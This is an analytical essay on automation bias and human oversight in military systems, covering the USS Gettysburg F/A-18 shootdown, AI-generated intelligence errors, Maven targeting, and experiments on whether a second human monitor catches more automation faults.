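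Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. They consider the two systems very similar, with comparable modes.

| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks a contact and leaves a person to identify it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies the contact | Automatic identification | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks |
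| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

In their account, the Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, reversing the original advice, and its training encouraged crews to trust the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and its training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

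The difference in staffing is real, and the Army's new command post resembled the control room of an Aegis ship. But the rest of the contrast is weaker. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it is not evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained. A crew could also have shot down the Tornado by following the manual's rule that if time is short and sailors cannot get a correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

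The systems also differ in design. Aegis crews can turn on some automatic functions separately and limit IFF queries to a chosen area, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points where an operator can influence it. Even with the Navy's attitude, an Army crew would have had fewer ways to intervene.

Aegis's record does not show that relying more on people is safer, either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the Vincennes as a counterexample. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Janes reports that the Navy's investigation blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser".

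## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a full control room that did not stop the launch

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The Gettysburg's screens showed the F/A-18s only as "unknown", and the people in its control room concluded they were missiles. In the 2003 shootdowns, by contrast, Patriot's computers had classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

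A year later the Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup means challenging a decision that looks wrong, firmly enough that the person making it must take notice. Many people on both the cruiser and the carrier were in a position to do that.

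### The night of the launches

The carrier's strike group (the ships and aircraft that operate with it) was protecting merchant shipping from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. According to Air Force Times, Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. The Gettysburg coordinated the group's air defences but had reached the Red Sea only on 18 December. It was the first ship of its class to go through a major modernisation, which made it the most advanced one in operation, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

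Around 5 p.m. UTC on 21 December, the carrier launched jets to attack targets in Yemen. The Houthis fired back with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators this had surprised him, and he called his superiors that night to voice his concern.

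The cruiser had been fending off missiles and drones until shortly before the launches, and Business Insider reports some confusion about whether the attack had ended. As the defending jets flew back, a new team took over in the control room. The cruiser also had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed on it. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

At 11:25 p.m. UTC, the cruiser fired at an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, until it turned toward them. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second jet. As TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts, its pilot accelerated and held off ejecting for "one more second". The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or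 two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

### What should have identified the jets

The crew had at least six ways to find out that the contacts were friendly. Accounts of the investigation in Air Force Times, TWZ and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describe a problem with each of them.

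| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) queries | The equipment failed on and off. Some encrypted replies never appeared on the screen, and some old ones stayed there |
| Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft broadcast their position and identity | It had worked badly for weeks, and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. |
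| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines tracking data from several ships and aircraft | The cruiser's IFF data did not match up with it |
| The cruiser's own radar | Coverage was low during the helicopter landing, until shortly before the launches |
| An E-2D radar plane overhead | Its radar was malfunctioning |
| The flight plan | The cruiser had no part in planning the attack, and people on watch did not understand when or how the jets would return |

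Some of these safeguards may have been less independent than they look. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one program in the ship's Aegis system persistently delayed three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and identifications from the electronic warfare equipment, which recognises an aircraft by its radar signals. His account is unofficial. He wrote it before the Navy finished its investigation and relied on people he did not name. If he is right, three apparently separate checks depended on the same software, which makes this a common-cause failure.

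Eyer also wrote that the Navy's engineers had delivered the program without telling the ship about these faults. A Navy officer later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Gettysburg's crew is therefore harder to blame for the fault itself, but they were still responsible for passing on what they knew about their equipment.

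### A fault the new watch did not know about

The outgoing operators did not pass on word of the IFF malfunction. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over while the jets were returning were unaware of it. Whether a friendly jet never sent a reply or the ship failed to process it, the operator sees a contact with no reply. An operator who does not know about the fault will therefore treat the missing reply as stronger evidence of a hostile contact than it is.

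Silence is weaker evidence of a missile when a fault stops some friendly jets from replying, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose an operator thinks a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that missiles never reply. If the equipment normally gets a reply from 95% of friendly jets, silence raises the probability of a missile to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. If a fault has cut the reply rate to 45%, silence raises it only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.55), or about 65%. An operator who also believes that every friendly aircraft has landed will already think a missile much more likely than a friendly jet, and may hardly need the silence to be convinced.

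The orders made this worse. Eyer wrote that ships under attack that night were supposed to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. The rule makes sense against fast missiles, but it means that a ship can treat a returning jet as a target when an IFF system is broken.

Like Bainbridge's manual operators, a watch team taking over during an air battle needs time to get a feel for the situation, including the positions of the aircraft and the state of its own equipment. An intermittent fault is easy to leave out of a handover because the equipment may be working at the time. Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours by the time of the launches, so it may have seemed fixed.

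Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people at all levels of the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, although several members of the crew told them that IFF failed often. The crew as a whole therefore had good reason to doubt the equipment, but the people using it at the critical moment did not know that it was faulty.

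This is partly over-trust and partly a lack of information. Someone who knows that a system is unreliable should ask about its condition before treating a missing reply as proof that an aircraft is hostile, and investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. But the new team had not watched the system fail that night, whereas the people in Parasuraman's experiment who kept checking automation of varying reliability had seen it fail.

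The crew's mistake looks closest to an omission error, because the equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly and the crew did not find this out another way. It was not a commission error, since no computer had classified the jets as missiles. More scepticism about IFF would have helped.

### Who knew, and who spoke up

According to Eyer, at least three people had evidence that the first jet was friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid encrypted IFF reply from it before the helicopter landing. When the radar picked the jet up again afterwards, someone labelled it a hostile missile, and for reasons Eyer could not explain, the operator did not stop the engagement.

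A second operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the software did not pass the message on. Eyer's essay suggested that the operator might have prevented the disaster by telling the captain aloud. ComNavOps (2025), an anonymous naval blogger, summarises a later interview with Eyer. In that account, the operator did call out "friendly" on the control room's voice circuit, but nobody who could have intervened registered it. The third person, on the carrier, said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but Eyer thought she was not persistent or forceful enough to get through.

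We should treat these details cautiously, because Eyer relied on unnamed sources and the two versions of the second operator's actions conflict. The official findings support the general picture, though. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators' conclusion that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The finding about time is most convincing for the carrier, whose crew was expecting the jets to land, and less so for the cruiser, where full radar coverage had returned only shortly before the first launch.

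After the first missile launched, there was very little time to save the second jet. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." News of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch for its admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

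TWZ reports that people did call for a cease-fire and that others ignored or did not hear them. Both accounts can be true if the callers could ask the cruiser to stop but not order it to. The delay cannot explain the first launch, and an order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second. Investigators still concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot.

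The admiral's staff worked under what Eyer calls "command by negation", in which the cruiser's captain could fire without asking and the admiral or the battle watch captain could overrule him. This is management by exception, with the captain in the machine's place. Nobody overruled him in time. Requiring the admiral's approval for each shot would have added a check, but against a real missile the delay could have led to the loss of a ship in the group.

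### The captain and the people around him

Investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him regain awareness.

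Their standard is demanding, because information can be available in a control room without reaching the captain. If Eyer's account is right, one identification was stuck in the software and another was lost in the noise, so neither helped Hodges when he had to decide. His call to his superiors counts against him more, since it shows he knew that extra friendly jets were flying that night. Investigators also thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and the crew's skills. This criticism is fairer than blaming him for what he did not know in the last few seconds, because he had weeks to address those problems.

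Other people had limited what he could do. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut the whole group's planned exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official said they had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else, and "just had to be like, that's done, that's done". The cruiser then spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. On the night of the shootdown, the carrier's air wing did not send its air defence briefing to every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the briefing.

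Eyer adds that the Gettysburg performed so poorly in training before the deployment that the Navy would once have failed it, but the Navy had too few such cruisers to hold one back. In the official report, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group, given its equipment and level of skill.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Investigators said that tiredness may have played a part, and that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the control room team to understand what was happening. This is plausible, since it was the middle of the night and the ship had just been under attack, but the investigators did not show that a rested crew would have decided differently.

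Eyer had feared that the Navy would put all the blame on one captain, but investigators concluded that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy has not said whom it punished. Hodges left the ship in January 2025 after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause.

### Many people, one faulty picture

The number of people in the control room gave less protection than it seemed to, because most of them saw the jets through the same computer system, which labelled the jets "unknown", and shared the belief that friendly aircraft had landed. Asking more of them for a second opinion would mostly have produced the same answer. On the Vincennes, by contrast, anyone who checked the altitude on a console could have corrected the mistaken report.

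The people who had better information had to get it to the captain. He was in charge of both the ship and the group's air defences, so nobody on board outranked him. An operator who told him to hold fire would have been contradicting him during an attack, and if the operator was wrong, a missile might hit the ship. People on the carrier faced less danger in speaking up, but they had hardly worked with the cruiser's crew.

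Training in forceful backup would help someone who knows the answer but hesitates to say it, such as the IFF operator in Eyer's account. It would do less for the operator in ComNavOps's version, who spoke up but wasn't heard and needed a clearer way to interrupt. Those who saw only an unknown contact had no specific objection to raise, although they could have asked whether IFF was working.

Since the shootdown, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The software repairs may matter more than the training. According to Eyer, the ship automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. With that safeguard working, the first jet could have survived even if no one in the control room had objected.

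## AI advice in military decisions

The computers on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg tracked aircraft and left the crews to identify them. Armed forces now also use *decision-support systems*, software that sifts intelligence and recommends a conclusion or a target, which a person can accept or reject. The Patriot crews of 2003 knew that a computer had classified their target, but a recommendation from a decision-support system may pass through several people, and the last may not know that it came from a machine.

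### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Few experiments on automation bias have involved soldiers. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets in May 2025 at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

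Participants classified pictures of aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether its advice would be right or wrong.

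The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. They counted how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. There were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched this way had first answered correctly.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
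| Easy pictures with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate the effect of bad advice because the totals appear to include every easy picture with AI advice, and that advice was right about half the time. The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% cover only wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and sex, but they still include people who had no right answer to give up because their first answer was wrong. If first answers were right as often as during practice, bad advice overturned about 35% of the public's right answers (18.2 ÷ 0.52) and 11% of the cadets' (8.3 ÷ 0.77).

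The cadets did better on all of these measures, but it is hard to say why. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets may have resisted the AI mainly because they were better at recognising the aircraft. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly.

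Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. The participants may therefore have been deferring to advice in general, and "automation bias" describes their errors only loosely. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as less tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is the study's best evidence that cadets adjust their trust sensibly, because the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random.

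The counts do not support the second main finding, that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice (44.4% against 45.1%). The AI gave the public correct advice on about 800 easy pictures, so 718 rejections would mean people refused it nine times out of ten. The measure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those who already agreed with the AI. Most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" were probably agreements too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The study therefore does not show whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice made them more likely to reject good advice.

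Participants had to answer before seeing the advice. An officer who receives a recommended target sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one, so people could defer more often in real operations than in the experiment.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The 702 members of the public came from a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 adults did the same task. According to Kahn and colleagues, that study found that reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with more knowledge and experience were better at judging it.

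If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to accept a bad recommendation, and only a longer education would help. But few people in the study were experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, so its measure of "AI background" depended more on how much people had used AI or heard about it. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 answered both correctly.

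The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, and they were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. In their model, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. However, the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

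### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

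*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the false conclusion. The analyst also had AI write this up in the military's usual format, so it looked like any other report when it reached commanders. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

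One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Officials have given no public account. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before.

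The analyst probably made a commission error. They passed on the chatbot's conclusion as fact, and officials later found the mistake by examining the underlying intelligence, so a careful check seems to have been possible. But nobody has described what the analyst checked or how much time they had. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias but notes that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used the AI.

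The commanders made the different mistake of trusting what looked like a colleague's work, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes had similarly trusted people he considered reliable. A warning about over-reliance on AI would not have helped the commanders unless someone had told them AI was involved.

A careless analyst could have written a false report without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it. A chatbot can also write up a weak finding as fluently as a strong one, so readers don't get the warning that clumsy or hesitant writing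 might have given them.

Officials caught the error through a cross-check, which they had time to do because boarding a ship takes preparation, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Nobody has explained what prompted the officials to cross-check, so the outcome may have depended on luck as much as on procedure.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters and critics have asked whether AI was partly responsible, because the US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets.

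The military's heavy use of Maven in the war is fairly well documented. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, which ran Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that it gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Before the war, one Army corps had used it to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, which also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

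Maven's part in the Minab strike is much less clear. Keating, citing The Washington Post and Bloomberg, writes that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike, and that the school was one of 1,000 targets US forces struck that day. He doesn't describe any officer who approved the strike because Maven recommended it, despite having evidence that the building was a school. Without evidence that this happened, we should not call the strike a case of automation bias. People working from outdated paper files could have made the same mistake.

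Speed may still have contributed. A single team reviewing all 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each. But several teams could have worked at once, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war, so this figure does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

Outdated data would also weaken human review. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are mistakes. Reviewers could spot ten by looking carefully at the information in front of them, but the other ten come from an outdated database that the reviewers also use. If they catch nine of the first ten and none of the others, 11 mistakes get through. Even perfectly attentive reviewers would miss ten, because catching those would require newer or independent information. Stale data is therefore a common-cause failure, since it affects both the recommendations and the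 review.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating. This should help if newer information is already in the system, but not if nobody has photographed or visited a site for years, because Maven would only be rechecking the same records.

A similar dispute concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. That would be automation bias if they could have checked the choices but did not. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders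 were responsible for a deliberate policy, and more careful operators would have changed little.

### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the computer

People who want humans to make the final decision often have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

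In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar also showed no missiles. He admitted that he had not been certain.

Most of these reasons came from outside the system that raised the alarm. Petrov knew what an attack ought to look like, and he had a second source of data. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither advantage, because a single anti-radiation missile was a believable threat and they had almost nothing else to check. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right on Petrov's night, so his example supports giving supervisors independent information more than it supports a general habit of doubting machines.

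### Is human approval enough?

Governments commonly treat human approval as the central safeguard, especially for nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A person can notice that a recommendation makes no sense, as Petrov did, and commanders can hold that person responsible afterwards. The cadets' results also offer some support for human approval, since the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice. In the case of the Chinese ship, people stopped the operation in time.

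Critics reply that a person can make the final decision and still base it on a machine's mistake. The boarding operation fits this worry because people made every decision in it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. Leaders may keep sole authority to launch, but AI elsewhere in the system could give them false confidence in the information they rely on.

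Speed is another objection. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to control decisions made with AI. Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their current form of oversight if targeting moves at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it and agree in advance which judgements people must make.

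Summers adds that checking a target involves more than confirming what it is. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still turn an ally against the war or lead local people to stop helping an army. An officer who only confirms that the machine has identified the right building has not considered any of this, and a faster system leaves less time for it.

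US policy does not settle the argument. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report. Under the department's broader AI principles, systems should be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel are responsible for using appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

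Meanwhile, the department is pressing its personnel to use AI more. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, launched a strategy in January 2026 to create an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it had to fight China. This is a serious reason to adopt AI, since slow decisions can also kill people in a war, but it does not show that the people approving the decisions can check them.

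The two sides may disagree less about people than about what counts as approval. An officer with fresh, independent information, enough time and permission to refuse can be a strong safeguard, but one who sees only the machine's summary can do little more than repeat its conclusion. The United States has endorsed part of a remedy in a 2023 declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had joined by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training might have helped the analyst who trusted the chatbot, but the commanders who received the report also needed to know where its conclusion had come from.

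## Does a second supervisor help?

Safety engineers use the term *human redundancy* for having two or more people do the same monitoring task so that one can catch what another misses. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that two-person checks and independent checks are common controls in high-hazard industries, and that people have confidence in them despite a lack of evidence that they work.

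### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose two people each miss 10% of a machine's faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss doesn't change the chance of the other's, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. A third such person would cut this to 0.1%.

People who do the same job in the same room are rarely independent. If both have the miss rate *q*, then

chance that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*),

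where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same faults. With *q* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of faults. The second person then catches only 45% of what the first one misses, instead of 90%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

When supervisors share a display, their misses can easily be highly correlated. Suppose that 5% of faults never appear on the screen, and that each of two supervisors independently misses 5% of the rest. Each misses just under 10% of all faults, and together they miss 5.2%. Adding more people to watch that screen could not bring the figure below 5%. Most of the crew on the Gettysburg were in this position.

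In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes common-cause failures from failures that cause other failures. If one operator glances at a screen and announces that all is well, a colleague may look less carefully, which is a failure of the second kind that a better screen would not prevent.

### When sharing a job reduces effort

Sharing responsibility for a task can also make each person try less hard, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire, partly because each guard might leave the work to the others.

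In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply by Bunn (2004), changes that assumption so that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards are otherwise independent.

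| Guards | Nobody loafs | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, adding a sixth guard makes the force useless, which is hard to believe. Bunn's version, in which the benefit levels off, seems more realistic. The second guard helps in both. But Bunn noted that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, and that it could even be reversed. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned may run away, whereas a larger force might stand and fight.

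Loafing can be a reasoned choice rather than laziness. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a theory that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the result. For example, the operator of the steam-heated tank could prevent an average loss of £20 per batch with a check that cost £5. If a colleague already catches 90% of the errors, the operator's check prevents an average loss of only £2, so it is no longer worth £5. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither of them checks.

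Research on simple tasks gives reason to expect that a second person could either help or hurt performance. Skitka cites one experiment in which nearly everyone thought of more word associations in company than alone. In another, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

### Student crews and professional crews

An experiment in Skitka's report for NASA compared pairs with individuals. In it, 48 students flew alone and another 96 flew in pairs, using the simulated aircraft and imperfect computer aid from her earlier experiment. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

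On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure. If a lone student missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 ÷ 6), two students whose misses were independent would both miss about 10% of them, or 0.6 events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, although it could have missed a small one.

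Skitka also varied the training. Students who heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average, and students who heard that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group also had to check, but first learned what omission and commission errors are and how people make them. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups, though still 43% of the wrong instructions. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it made no difference.

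None of these measures reduced omission errors, and the journal version by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reports the same result. One likely reason is that an instruction prompts people to remember their training, but they get no such prompt when the aid fails to announce an event.

The experiment does not show why the second student added so little. Skitka counted errors but did not record what each person looked at. The co-pilots may have put in less effort or been absorbed in the arithmetic. Some may have noticed a problem but failed to convince the student who controlled the buttons.

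Researchers at NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, and automation bias persisted in their two-person crews too. Training and experience therefore do not make a crew immune. But every pilot flew with a partner, so the experiment could not directly measure how many errors the second pilot prevented.

### Counting the checks

Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin recorded the checking itself. They had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. The participants did sums to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised a computer that reported on one reaction chamber at a time. To check a report fully, they had to click to open two raw readings. If they clicked on nothing within five seconds, the report disappeared.

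Some participants did everything alone. The others shared the supervision with a partner, who sat at the next desk behind a partition. The researchers told each pair not to talk and said they would evaluate only the pair's combined result. A report counted as checked if either partner had checked it.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
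| Two partners together | 125 |
| Expected from two independent people at the solo rate | 137 |
| Expected from two independent people at the partnered rate | 119 |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks. The pairs covered only 125 reports, between the two expected figures of 119 and 137, which are calculated from the averages above them. If partners had tended to skip the same reports, they would have covered fewer than 119, so the shortfall from 137 seems to come entirely from reduced effort.

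Pairs checked 125 reports and lone workers checked 112. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second person may still have helped. Pairs left 19 reports unchecked, 40% fewer than the 32 lone workers left. If the two groups were the same size, there were only nine pairs, too few to tell whether this improvement was real. The partners made 169 full checks between them, 57 more than a lone worker, to cover only 13 more reports. Most of the advantage came early in the session, because lone workers checked more as it went on and people with partners checked slightly less.

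The computer in this experiment never made a mistake, so the results cover skipped checks but not missed faults. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together, a pair did no better than one person.

A 25% loss from loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a partner when people already do the job well alone. If a lone worker finds 60% of failures, each partner finds 45%, and two independent partners find 70% between them. If a lone worker finds 90%, each partner finds 67.5%, and together they find 89%.

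Cymek told some pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. These people checked about as much as those working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than a single person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found with 46 participants that expecting such feedback reduced loafing. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a backup could make people doing a routine error-checking task feel more or less accountable, depending on its status. Accountability could make them work more accurately and for longer.

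The effect may be weaker in professional crews. Mosier's team tried to make airline pilots more accountable, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because the pilots already expected to answer for their mistakes. Students in a laboratory have little reason to care whether a simulated plant runs safely unless they are held accountable for it.

### Should the two people talk?

Strangers separated by a partition and working in silence also don't represent a real crew well. Colleagues in a control room can divide up the work, ask each other questions and notice when someone is struggling. But if they talk before both have looked for themselves, one can adopt the other's mistake.

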